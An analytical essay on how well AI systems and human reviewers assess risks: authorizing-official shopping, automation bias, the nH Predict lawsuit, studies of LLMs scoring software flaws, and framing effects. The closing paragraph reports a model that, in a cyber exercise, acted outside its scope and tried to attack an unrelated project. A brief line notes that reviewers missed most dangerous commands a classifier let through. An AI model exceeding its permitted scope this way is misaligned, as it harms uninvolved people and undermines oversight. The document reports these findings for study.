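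The officials who accept risks for the US armed forces vary too. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials. Carroll reports that they use different forms and methods of assessment and tolerate different levels of risk. One may insist that a program meet several hundred security requirements before it starts, while another accepts a system that meets a small set of critical ones. An assessment can range from a telephone call to a physical inspection.

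Authorizing officials have long queues and no central directory lists them, so programs and contractors look for any official who will take them on. People in the field call this "authorizing official shopping". Carroll writes that it encourages programs to seek out officials who seem to demand less paperwork and less stringent assessments.

Shopping makes noise more dangerous. Suppose that a system is too insecure to use, and that each of five officials has an independent 20% chance of missing this and approving it. If the program must go to one official chosen at random, the chance of a bad approval is 20%. If it can go from one to the next until somebody agrees, the chance is

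1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

Each official is as careful as before, but the program now benefits if any one of them makes a mistake. A single machine applying a single standard would stop this, at least until contractors learned to reword their applications and resubmit them.

Carroll's evidence is qualitative. She found no government-wide data even on how long approvals take, so she relied on documents, practitioners' accounts and an invented drone program as an illustration. The report doesn't show how often a lenient official approved something insecure. She also doesn't want every system to meet identical requirements, since a payroll system and a drone that guards an airfield face different threats.

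She also describes incentives that might not affect a machine. Officials may get in trouble after a breach, but nobody holds them accountable for a delay, so the safe choice is to say no or ask for more documents. Officials who don't know a technology well also tend to trust an application that "looks right". A model has no career to protect, but its developers still have to decide how much a breach matters compared with a delay, and they might get this wrong for every program at once.

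### What reviewers catch and what they miss

Many organisations let a machine judge and a person approve, hoping to get the benefits of both. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that such review can become "procedural theater", in which a person is present but does too little to stop an error. In Spatola's own research, people who received direct answers from an AI relied on it more over time and later missed even obvious mistakes.

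*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy dropped from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

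That experiment used no real AI, and few hospitals would knowingly buy a product that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40. Results from recent experiments are more mixed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. The effect of effort is worrying because approval screens often make agreeing much easier than disagreeing, for example by requiring one click to approve a case but a written explanation to refuse it.

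*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports on 122 hard questions on which an AI had little confidence in its answers. The AI was right on 46 and wrong on 76. When the researchers showed people the AI's leading answers, accuracy rose well above normal on the 46 but hardly changed on the 76, where people adopted wrong answers more often than not. This pattern didn't appear when people worked on smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answer. An organisation that sends its AI's lowest-confidence cases to a person, along with the AI's answers, may therefore get less independent judgement than it expects.

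The most encouraging result comes from courts. A default judgment is a ruling against somebody who has not responded to a lawsuit, and a reviewer must check that the claim meets a list of legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant working alone beat unassisted reviewers on every requirement. But reviewers who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes, and they outperformed it on most requirements. They accepted some wrong recommendations that they would have avoided without help, but they gained more from the correct ones.

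These reviewers may have done so much better than the radiologists because they could check the documents to see whether a legal requirement was met, such as whether the court papers reached the right address. Radiologists have no such check for a doubtful shadow on a mammogram. If that explains the difference, sign-off should work better for "does this product delete location data after 30 days?" than for "is this product low-risk?"

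The results also depend on who is tested. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Where experts did something close to their normal job, the bias was much weaker or absent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticises controlled studies of oversight for mostly using artificial checking tasks. The laboratory figures therefore probably overstate how often conscientious specialists give in to a machine, though they may be fairly accurate for bored ones.

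A trial with real patients found no sign of the problem. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors whose patients had first used a chatbot with those of doctors whose patients had not. The two sets were almost indistinguishable, which suggests that doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. It might also mean that the assessments had little effect, good or bad, on what doctors decided.

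People can ignore good advice as well as follow bad advice. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions when they got a tool for scoring defendants' risk, then drifted back to their old habits.

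#### When a reviewer makes things worse

A reviewer can improve on a machine's judgments only by changing them, and some of the changes will be mistakes. Suppose a machine judges 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 20 of the errors (40%) but also overturns about 10 of the 950 correct answers (1%). The review is still useful, because it reduces the errors from 50 to about 40.

Now the company buys a better machine that gets only 10 wrong, and keeps the same reviewer. She catches 4 of the 10 and again overturns 1% of the correct answers, which is about 10. That leaves about 16 errors, compared with 10 if nobody had reviewed the machine's answers. She is as accurate as before, but the machine now makes so few errors that she adds more than she catches. This is the best argument for removing human sign-off, and it gets stronger as models improve.

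But the calculation counts all errors equally. If the reviewer can only stop products, her 10 mistakes might each delay a harmless one by a week, while one of her 4 catches might save somebody's life. Most companies would accept those delays to save a life. Whether her review is worthwhile in practice depends on how much harm the delays do and whether she catches the serious errors or only the trivial ones.

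A second check is most valuable when it catches what the first one misses, but a tired reviewer may catch little of that. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, the testers stopped only about 5% of the dangerous commands that its classifier missed.

### nH Predict

Critics of human sign-off most often cite a case about care for older Americans after they leave hospital. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65, and many of them get it through plans run by private insurers. The insurer UnitedHealth owns a company called naviHealth, which used an algorithm named nH Predict to estimate how many days a patient would need in a nursing home. naviHealth's staff followed patients' progress, and company doctors decided when the plan would stop paying.

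On paper, people were therefore making the decisions. But in November 2023 the health news site STAT News reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the number of days the algorithm predicted, down from an earlier target of 3%.

For a prediction of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left practically no room for judgement. If it applied to an average over many patients, a case worker who gave one frail woman three extra days would have had to take three days from others. Either way, the company measured reviewers by how closely their decisions matched the predictions they were supposed to check.

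Families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota that same month. They allege that the company used the algorithm in place of doctors' judgement and disciplined employees who departed from it. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was only a guide to the care a patient might need, and that its doctors made coverage decisions under Medicare's rules.

The complaint also alleges an error rate of 90%, because about nine in ten appeals against refusals succeeded. According to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed. That result is compatible with 18 wrong refusals or with 9,000, since the patients who appeal are probably those with the strongest cases, or with relatives who have time to fight. The high success rate is still a good reason to examine the other refusals.

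In February 2025 the judge, John Tunheim, dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let the families pursue their claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contract and its duty of good faith. Those claims depend partly on the insurance documents, in which UnitedHealth told customers that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions and did not mention an algorithm. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

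If STAT's account is right, the staff had a strong reason not to check nH Predict's predictions, so their agreement with it is not evidence that the predictions were good or that people are incapable of checking an algorithm. By contrast, the German banks that almost always refused a loan after a poor SCHUFA score were free to lend anyway.

### The same mistake everywhere

A machine's judgement isn't necessarily right, even if human sign-off is often nominal and human judgement is noisy. Sunstein describes a competition in which 160 teams used years of detailed records to predict how the lives of children from poor and unstable families would turn out. No team did well, and their predictions were much closer to each other than to what happened, so anybody who judged them by their agreement would have trusted them far too much.

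A machine that scores consistently can also have learned from one group of people who don't. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt a model that predicts CVSS answers from the description of a flaw and tested it on scores from different organisations. For one organisation, its accuracy in predicting whether an attacker must trick a user into helping fell by about 40%. They warn that such a model may be learning a particular scorer's appetite for risk instead of severity. A company that used it would get consistent scores and might never notice that they reflected that scorer's habits.

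A shared error also concentrates the harm. Suppose 100 tanks have the same hidden weakness. If ten inspectors check ten tanks each, and each inspector has a one in five chance of not knowing about the weakness, on average 20 tanks will pass when they should fail. If one model checks all 100 with the same one in five chance of not knowing, the average is also 20, but the model will pass either all of the tanks or none of them.

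The company may not care which pattern it gets if the problem is rattling trim. It probably should care if the problem is leaking tanks above a village's water supply, because the emergency services may be able to handle 20 leaks in different places but may not be able to handle 100. With ten inspectors, there is also a good chance that one of them will know about the weakness and tell the others.

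Once somebody discovers the weakness, though, the model is easier to correct than the inspectors are. Engineers can fix the model and use it to reassess all 100 tanks by the evening, while retraining ten inspectors takes longer and one of them may forget. But a uniform error is more dangerous until somebody finds it, so it is important to have a check that does not share the model's weakness.

A person who reads the machine's answer and clicks "approve" is a poor check of that kind. It is better to have the person estimate the risk before seeing the machine's answer, because disagreements then show which cases need another look. Mills, a behavioural scientist, largely accepts Sunstein's theoretical position but argues in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society* (2023) that it needs empirical and technical qualifications to keep people from misusing algorithms. One such qualification concerns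 what the machine replaces. The reviewers in the default-judgment experiment caught most of the assistant's errors, and a court that removed them because radiologists in another experiment had done badly would lose a check that worked.

If an insurer in naviHealth's position dropped its reviewers, the results might hardly change, but it wouldn't learn whether the algorithm was any good. To learn that, it could keep the reviewers, drop the 1% target and see how often they disagree with the algorithm when nobody penalises them for it.

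## How accurately AI systems score risks

Researchers usually test AI risk scoring by giving a model cases that people have already scored and counting how often its scores match theirs. An insurer could run a small version of this test by comparing an algorithm's predictions with its reviewers' decisions. Most of the published results come from language models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer models have overtaken these, so the results are more useful for identifying which mistakes to look for than for estimating how often a current model makes them.

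### Software flaws

In the largest of these tests, Jafarikhah and colleagues gave six models the short public descriptions of more than 31,000 software flaws. The models answered the eight questions behind each CVSS score, and the researchers compared their answers with the published ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, with 79% of its answers correct on average.

Someone who never read the descriptions and always gave the commonest answer would have been right 57% of the time. How much GPT-5 improved on this varied a lot from question to question:

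| Question | Always giving the commonest answer | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker strike from (for example, over a network)? | 73% | 88% |
| Is the attack easy or difficult? | 84% | 85% |
| Does the attacker need special rights? | 50% | 72% |
| Does a user have to do something to help? | 63% | 89% |
| Does the damage spread beyond the flawed component? | 68% | 77% |
| How much harm to confidentiality? | 45% | 76% |
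| How much harm to integrity? | 37% | 78% |
| How much harm to availability? | 40% | 68% |

An average of 79% on the questions does not mean that 79% of the scores are right. If a mistake on one question had nothing to do with mistakes on the others, the chance of getting all eight right would be

0.88 × 0.85 × 0.72 × 0.89 × 0.77 × 0.76 × 0.78 × 0.68 ≈ 0.15

The real share is probably higher, because mistakes tend to occur in the same badly described flaws. Some wrong answers also barely change the score.

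The six models made many of the same mistakes. All six misjudged availability for the same 28.7% of flaws, and a program that combined their answers was right only about one percentage point more often than GPT-5 alone. A company that has a second model check the first may therefore get less protection than it expects. Jafarikhah and colleagues blame the descriptions of the flaws, which often leave out facts such as the rights an attacker needs. Part of their evidence is GPT-4o's own account of its errors, which may be unreliable, but missing facts would explain why such different models failed on the same flaws.

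The researchers also had to hide each flaw's official identification number, because models that saw it recalled the published score instead of working it out. A test that includes such clues overstates how accurately a model would score a flaw that has no published score yet.

#### Bug-bounty reports

Many companies pay a reward, or "bug bounty", to outsiders who find flaws in their software. The finders' reports are much fuller than the public descriptions of flaws. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 240 such reports for which the finder and the software's maker had already agreed on a CVSS score. Even with this extra detail, the best models, GPT-4o and the largest version of Llama 3.1, each put 119 of the 240 flaws at the right severity level (49.6%). Calling every flaw "medium" would have been right for 94 (39.2%). Extra training on past reports raised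 one small model to 56%, but the researchers chose the training settings using the same 240 reports, so that figure is probably too high.

Most of the errors were overestimates. Whatever instructions the researchers used, every model overrated at least 45% of the reports, and the worst overrated 91%. Of the 240 flaws, 25 were of low severity, but no model recognised more than one of these as such when the instructions contained a worked example.

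One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, and mentioned that the attacker could then plant a program to control the server. The agreed score for harm to confidentiality was "none", because the flaw itself reveals no data, but every model that gave a usable answer rated it high. The models also tended to give the worst-case score when a report left something out, although CVSS scores are supposed to be based on what the report supports. Feng and colleagues point out that one plausible attack is enough to justify a high score, but a low score requires evidence that nothing worse is possible, which reports rarely include.

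Overrating a single flaw is usually safer than underrating it, but overrating many can delay urgent repairs. If a team can repair ten flaws a week and the model marks forty as urgent, the few that really are urgent may have to wait behind harmless ones.

Feng and colleagues also tried two current models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, on four reports. One described a website that let people change an account's email address without entering a password. Opus scored the flaw 6.1 on the grounds that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the report did not claim. The researchers then used a model to rewrite the report so that it separated the finder's claims from what the demonstration had shown, and Opus scored the new version 4.2. Four reports are too few to measure accuracy, but the example suggests that a more capable model may still overrate flaws,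 since it may be better at working out how an attack could continue.

### Specialist training and evidence

A general model may interpret a flaw correctly but fail to apply the conventions for scoring it. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (Pan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes 72 flaws that let an attacker plant a script on a website, where it later runs in visitors' browsers. By convention, CVSS always counts this as damage that spreads beyond the flawed component. The best of three general models got this right for 11 of the 72 flaws. Adding worked examples to the instructions raised the number to 59. An older program trained on past scores got all 72 right.

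Pan and colleagues built a specialist system called EAVA. General models first summarise the screenshots and long pieces of code in a report and describe what the affected software is for. A small model, trained on past flaws, then picks out the relevant clues, explains what they imply and answers each CVSS question. The researchers trained EAVA on the older of their 6,446 reports and tested it on the newest.

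The systems' severity levels were measured with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a system misses cases that deserve a label or gives the label to cases that don't. EAVA scored 0.67, the best earlier program 0.59, and the general models between 0.41 (GPT-4.1) and 0.57 (Llama 3.3). Writing out the reasoning seems to have helped, because a version of EAVA that gave only the answers scored 0.57.

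The explanations are also meant to let people check the answers. Eight security practitioners reviewed 320 of EAVA's answers with the evidence for each. By the official scores, 36 of the answers were wrong, and the practitioners chose the official answer in only 12 of those cases. Automation bias may explain some of the other 24, but in 18 of them the public information did not settle the question or the official score was itself doubtful, which leaves six clearer failures. Everyone in the experiment worked with EAVA, so the results can't show whether the evidence misled anyone.

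The practitioners rated EAVA's evidence as factually accurate even when its answer was wrong. In those cases, EAVA had usually described the flaw correctly but misapplied the CVSS criteria, or given evidence too general to support one answer over another. A reviewer who only checks that the cited facts are in the report would miss such errors.

Specialist training made an even bigger difference in an older and much smaller study. Esposito and Palagiano (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Preliminary Security Risk Analysis*, asked GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, and seven human experts whether excerpts from an Italian security company's past analyses contained a security risk. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "more information needed". GPT-3.5 got 52.5% right before specialist training and 90% after training on 70 of the company's examples. The experts scored between 60%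 and 100%, and the trained model beat six of them. It took 18 seconds, while the experts took about 7 to 15 minutes. Esposito (2025), in *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos*, reprints the study, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

The percentages are consistent with a test of 40 cases, in which the trained model made four mistakes and three of the experts it beat made eight each. With so few cases, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 96%. The experts also had very different backgrounds. Two were cipher operators and one was a system administrator with three years' experience, while the person who made no mistakes was a security director with 45 years' experience.

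Noticing a risk may be easier than deciding how big it is. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (2025), a model looked for usability problems in websites and rated each from 0 to 4. Its ratings varied more between runs than its decisions about whether a problem existed, though a five-step scale also leaves more room for variation than a yes or no.

### The right order at the wrong level

Models can also rate risks lower than people do. For *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) invented a supplier and wrote its replies to 18 questions about its security. In one reply, the supplier says it has listed about 85% of its software and updates the list by hand. Five models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Scout) and 50 professionals rated the risk in each reply from 0 to 10.

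The models largely agreed with the people about which replies were more worrying, but their average rating was lower, at 1.94 compared with 3.60. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly.

How much this matters depends on how the company uses the ratings. If it only wants to decide which replies to investigate first, the models' ranking is fairly good. But if it investigated every reply rated 3 or higher, it would investigate 17 of the 18 replies using the people's average ratings and only 3 using the models'. Adding the average gap of 1.66 to each of the models' ratings would raise that number only to 12, and the company would need the people's ratings to calculate the gap.

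The data show only that the models rated the risk lower than these 50 professionals did. Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk, but the supplier is fictional, so nobody can find out whether attackers would have broken in. The professionals also disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, and only 21 of them worked in information security. The senior professionals gave higher ratings (3.87 on average) than the rest (3.12). The difference between the less senior group's average and GPT-5's (2.92) could easily be due to chance.

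AI judges made the opposite error in a study of factual mistakes. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) had 21 models answer 10,000 questions, and other models rated each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (an invention stated with confidence). A manual audit found that 33.5% of the AI judges' ratings of 2 were too high, compared with 13.7% of the human raters' 2s. Two AI judges also agreed with each other less than two people did (0.37 compared with 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement). But for the 15 models that people had checked, AI and human ratings produced nearly the same ranking of models by how quickly their errors became rarer as severity increased.

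In both studies, the AI ratings ranked risks more reliably than they set the level of each risk, although the levels were off in different directions. The direction may have differed between the bug reports and the supplier because the models' ratings followed the tone of the text. People who report bugs usually earn more for severe flaws, and their reports stress what could go wrong. Pinto and colleagues deliberately made the supplier's replies mostly positive, because real suppliers write that way.

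This is only a guess, since the two studies used different models and scales. It would be easy to test by giving a model an alarming and a reassuring version of the same facts. A company should probably do this before letting a model score questionnaires that product teams have filled in about their own products.

### Engineering hazards

Car makers use a more structured scale, set out in the standard ISO 26262. Engineers rate how badly a malfunction could hurt someone (severity), how often a car is in a situation where that could happen (exposure) and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm (controllability). The three ratings determine a safety level, which sets how strictly the company must develop and test the system. *SAFARI* (2026) evaluates several leading AI models on real hazard analyses from industry, including the three ratings and the resulting level. According to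 the paper, most earlier work consisted of case studies and descriptions of particular systems.

LASAR, an earlier tool, works with a safety engineer and proposes the three ratings with reasons for each. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), on using language models in another hazard analysis method, expresses scepticism that they can reason about things like severity, though this is an informed opinion rather than a test result.

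In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, Iqbal (2026) tested five models on the narrower task of judging sensor readings, using 60 scenarios. The models were at least 97.5% accurate when a single reading was over its safety limit. When several readings were high at once but each was still under its limit, they gave no precautionary warning. On those scenarios, they scored from 0 to 0.21 on one measure and from 0 to 0.59 on another, where 1 is perfect.

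If the temperature, pressure and level of flammable gas in a chemical store are each at 90% of their limits, no single alarm will sound, but an experienced operator might well clear the building. The models tested were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Llama 3.1 and versions of DeepSeek and Kimi, and a current model might notice the combination. Ordinary software has compared readings with single limits for decades, so a language model's near-perfect result on that task is no reason to buy one.

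Failure analysis also requires considering parts in combination. Younus and colleagues explain that a failure in one part causes a failure in the larger unit that contains it, and so on up to the whole vehicle. A bent plastic bracket might be a nuisance in a window motor but deadly in a steering column. A model given only a description of the bracket can't score its severity sensibly, even with extensive engineering knowledge.

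### The problem of the reference standard

In most of these tests, a model is "wrong" when it disagrees with people. The tests differ in whose scores they use as the reference standard, meaning the answers that count as correct, and in how old their models are:

| Test | Newest general models in the test | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| Esposito and Palagiano | GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | The company's own past analyses |
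| Feng and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), and Claude Opus 5.5 on four reports | Scores agreed between finder and software maker |
| Pan and colleagues | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | The US government's database |
| Jafarikhah and colleagues | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Published CVSS answers |
| Pinto and colleagues | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | Average ratings of 50 professionals |

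Human scorers disagree, so some of the models' apparent errors must come from the reference scores. Feng and colleagues looked up their four sample reports in the government database and found that three had a different score there. The database gave the flaw that let people change an email address 3.5, while the finder and the software's maker had agreed on 8.1. Opus's first score of 6.1 was therefore 2.6 points above the database score and 2 points below the agreed score. Its score for the rewritten report was closer to the database score and further from the agreed one.

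An unreliable reference also limits how well any model can score. Suppose careful experts would each agree with the reference on 75% of cases. A model exactly as good as they are would also score about 75%, and one that scored 95% would probably have learned the habits of whoever supplied the reference. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how closely independent experts agree on bug-bounty reports, so they can't tell how much of the models' 50% failure rate is caused by the models' own errors.

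Another way to test the scores is to compare them with what happens later. None of the tests in the table did this, and for rare harms it takes a long time. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 tanks a 0.4% chance of leaking this year, and four of them leak. That is exactly the number predicted, but four leaks would not be very surprising if the true chance were 0.2% or 0.8%, so after a year the company still couldn't rule out that the model was wrong by a factor of two.

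If a harm has never happened, an AI system's score for that risk can only be compared with other estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has human experts estimate probabilities separately, discuss them and revise them. It also runs the exercise with language models simulating the experts. Agreement between the two groups is reassuring only to the extent that the human experts are right.

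#### What an average hides

A system's average accuracy doesn't show which cases it gets wrong. Feng and colleagues also tested a simple program that counts words and does no reasoning. It got 42.9% of the severity levels right, the same as the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 when that model was given no worked example. But the word counter called most flaws "medium" and rated none of the 43 critical ones as critical, whereas DeepSeek-R1, when wrong, tended to rate flaws too severely.

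The averages also conflict on whether newer models do better. On the same 31,000 flaws, GPT-5 was right 79% of the time and GPT-4o, which is 15 months older, 73%. Feng and colleagues saw no such improvement among their eight models, and partly for this reason did not run the full test on the newest and most expensive models. That is a weak reason, since all eight are nearly two years old or older. In their four sample reports, Opus calculated every score correctly, while some of the older models had made arithmetic mistakes.

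### What is ready for routine use

Language models are accurate enough to draft the parts of a risk score that depend on facts stated in the text. GPT-5 was right almost 90% of the time about where an attack could be launched from and whether it required a user to do something. The model should be allowed to answer "unknown" so that it doesn't have to guess. An ordinary program should do the arithmetic, which takes little effort and prevents calculation errors.

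Models can also rank cases roughly, provided that someone eventually reviews all of them. Letting software clear every case that a model rates as low is riskier. In the bug-bounty test, the models rarely rated low-severity flaws as low, so such a rule would have cleared very few of the cases it was meant to clear. With the invented supplier, a rule that cleared everything below 3 would have let through 15 of the 18 replies. A company can't know in advance which of these problems it will have, so it needs to test the model on its own past cases.

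The trial has to include enough severe cases to measure how often the model misses them. If the model catches all of 60 severe cases, the company can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 5% of cases like them. If only one case in 50 is severe, a random sample would need about 3,000 cases to include 60, so selecting severe cases deliberately allows a much smaller trial.

Other parts of a score depend on facts that no description contains. In the same thesis, Esposito compared 1,626 flaws in 105 open-source projects and found that flaws of the same type had different severities in the government database, so the type alone does not determine the severity. The danger from a flaw in the hospital's server depends on whether outsiders can reach the server, which wards need it and whether the backups work. The danger from a warehouse robot depends on how close the packers stand.

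A more capable model will also lack this information unless somebody gives it access to the network map or the maintenance records. Even general background can help a little. EAVA's F1 for severity was 0.67 with information about the affected software's purpose and 0.65 without it. With access to internal records, a model may well do better than a busy analyst who has no time to look anything up, but its accuracy would then depend on whether the records are right. If the hospital's inventory wrongly lists the main server as a spare laptop, the model will probably score the risk too low.

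## How steady AI systems are about which risks to run

A model could score every software flaw accurately and still make the wrong decisions for a hospital. The scores measure how big each risk is, but whether to accept a risk also depends on how much the hospital would give up for certainty, and two well-run hospitals may differ about that.

### A sure outcome or a gamble

Suppose a charity is about to lose its £600,000 reserve. It can either save £200,000 for certain or take a gamble that has a one in three chance of saving everything and otherwise saves nothing. The gamble also saves £200,000 on average (1/3 × £600,000), so the choice depends on the charity's *risk attitude*. A risk-averse charity takes the certain £200,000, and a risk-seeking one gambles.

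Either choice can be sensible. A charity that has to pay £200,000 in wages on Friday should take the sure amount, but one that will close unless it repays a £600,000 loan might as well gamble. The trustees can define their attitude to risk more exactly by asking how small the sure amount would have to be before they preferred the gamble. If the answer is £150,000, they can write that figure into the mandate they give to a manager or a machine.

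An AI system's attitude to risk matches this mandate if the system also switches at about £150,000. It should do so every time, whether the money is described as saved or lost, and whether the question comes alone or in the middle of a long task. A model that always switched at £50,000 would be steady but wrong for this charity.

### Lotteries and portfolios

Many of the 2025 experiments tested models against prospect theory, a 1979 account of how people make choices. It holds that people tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) gave five language models a range of scenarios and reported the same pattern in the models' choices.

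Later work made this look less general. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) sampled 256 answers to each lottery and found that prospect theory fitted some models but not others when the chances were given as numbers. The results also depended on whether the chances were given as numbers or words. A risk attitude measured with "a 10% chance" may therefore not carry over to a report that uses "unlikely" for the same event.

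The language of the question may matter too. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, compared two models with people who had answered the same kind of questions. Both models were more risk-averse than the people. For the data from Nanjing and Hong Kong, the models' predictions were further from people's answers when the questions were in Chinese than when they were in English.

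A more recent experiment looked at investments. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between assets that differed in expected return and in standard deviation, which measures how widely the outcomes vary. In one of their examples, option A returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and option B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. They summarised each model's attitude as a single number. In a simple formula of this kind, the value of an asset is

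value = return − *k* × (standard deviation)²

where a larger *k* means a stronger dislike of risk. If *k* is 0.01, A is worth 5 − 1 = 4 and B is worth 12 − 4 = 8, so B wins. If *k* is 0.03, A is worth 2 and B is worth 0, so A wins. Both investors are risk-averse, but they buy different things.

All twelve models were risk-averse, though the degree varied by developer. A firm that switched AI suppliers could therefore change how much risk it runs without anyone deciding to. The models were consistent in some ways. They almost never chose an asset that was worse in both respects, and if they preferred A to B and B to C, they preferred A to C. But how strongly a model favoured an option could change with the option's position in the list, or when a third option that nobody should want was added.

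This affects close decisions much more than easy ones. A language model gives each possible answer an internal score and turns the scores into probabilities. If there are only two answers, the chance of the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*t*))

where *d* is how far its score is ahead of the other and *t*, the "temperature", is a setting that makes the output more or less random. With *t* at 1, a lead of 4 gives a 98% chance and a lead of 0.2 gives 55%. Suppose that listing the options in the other order takes 0.5 off the lead. The 98% becomes 97%, which nobody would notice. The 55% becomes 43%, so the model now usually gives the opposite answer.

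### The same choice in different words

The largest differences come from describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used four emergencies that put 600 people, 600 units of equipment, 600 hectares or $600,000 at stake. Each had a safe option that kept a third for certain and a gamble that kept everything or nothing. In the outbreak, for instance, the safe option was described as either "200 people are saved for certain" or "400 people will die for certain".

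The researchers ran every combination of model, scenario and wording 30 times. They also let the models read up to four of seven "information cards", which covered things like costs, side effects and the worst case. The table gives the share of runs in which each model chose the safe option without any cards, and the gap between the two wordings in percentage points (calculated before rounding):

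| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap | Gap with up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |

Without cards, someone could nearly always have got Llama 4 Maverick to approve a gamble by describing the outcomes as losses. People show the same tendency, though perhaps less strongly. Among 198 students who faced the four original scenarios, the gap was 19 points in decisions made after reading at most one card. That figure is hard to compare with the models' gaps because the students always saw the gain scenarios first, and the gain and loss scenarios described different emergencies.

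Extra information seems to have helped most of the models, but it's hard to tell how much. Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble, so they may have pushed a model towards the safe option without making it less sensitive to wording. More cards also did not always help, as Qwen3's gap was 2 points with two cards and 10 with four.

Small changes of wording also made a difference. Chandramouli and Gernand tried two paraphrases of each original scenario, keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording the same. Without cards, the gap varied across the three versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

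Repeating a question could change the answer too. GPT-4o's 59% is 71 safe choices in 120 runs, and since each scenario had 30 runs, at least one scenario must have produced both answers. (The order of the two options also varied from run to run.) If a model refused a risky release 59% of the time at random, a team that submitted it three times would get at least one approval with a probability of

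1 − 0.59³ ≈ 0.79

Someone who wants a risk accepted can ask the same model again until it accepts, much as they might look for an authorizing official who will. A lower temperature would make the answers more repeatable, but the model could still consistently give one answer when a choice is worded as a gain and the opposite answer when the same choice is worded as a loss.

These results probably don't describe the best current models. All six models tested are from 2024 or 2025 and answered immediately, whereas most leading models now reason at length first. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which conversational models were sensitive to whether choices were worded as gains or losses, but reasoning models were not. Organisations that score thousands of cases a day may still prefer a cheap model that answers immediately, so they would have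 to test the model they use.

Giving advice may raise a different problem from choosing between two options. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) stated the same probability as a gain or a loss in requests for high-stakes advice. According to Chandramouli and Gernand's summary, this changed the type of recommendation in about a third of the matched sets of requests, across seven models. Most of the changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and direct reversals were less common. If uncertain cases go to a person, the wording of a report could determine whether anybody looks at it.

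### What a model says and what it does

A model's answer to a short question about a risk may not reliably predict what it does after hours of work on a task. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in retrieving data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had no connection to the test. AISI (2026) reported in October that the incident caused no real-world harm.

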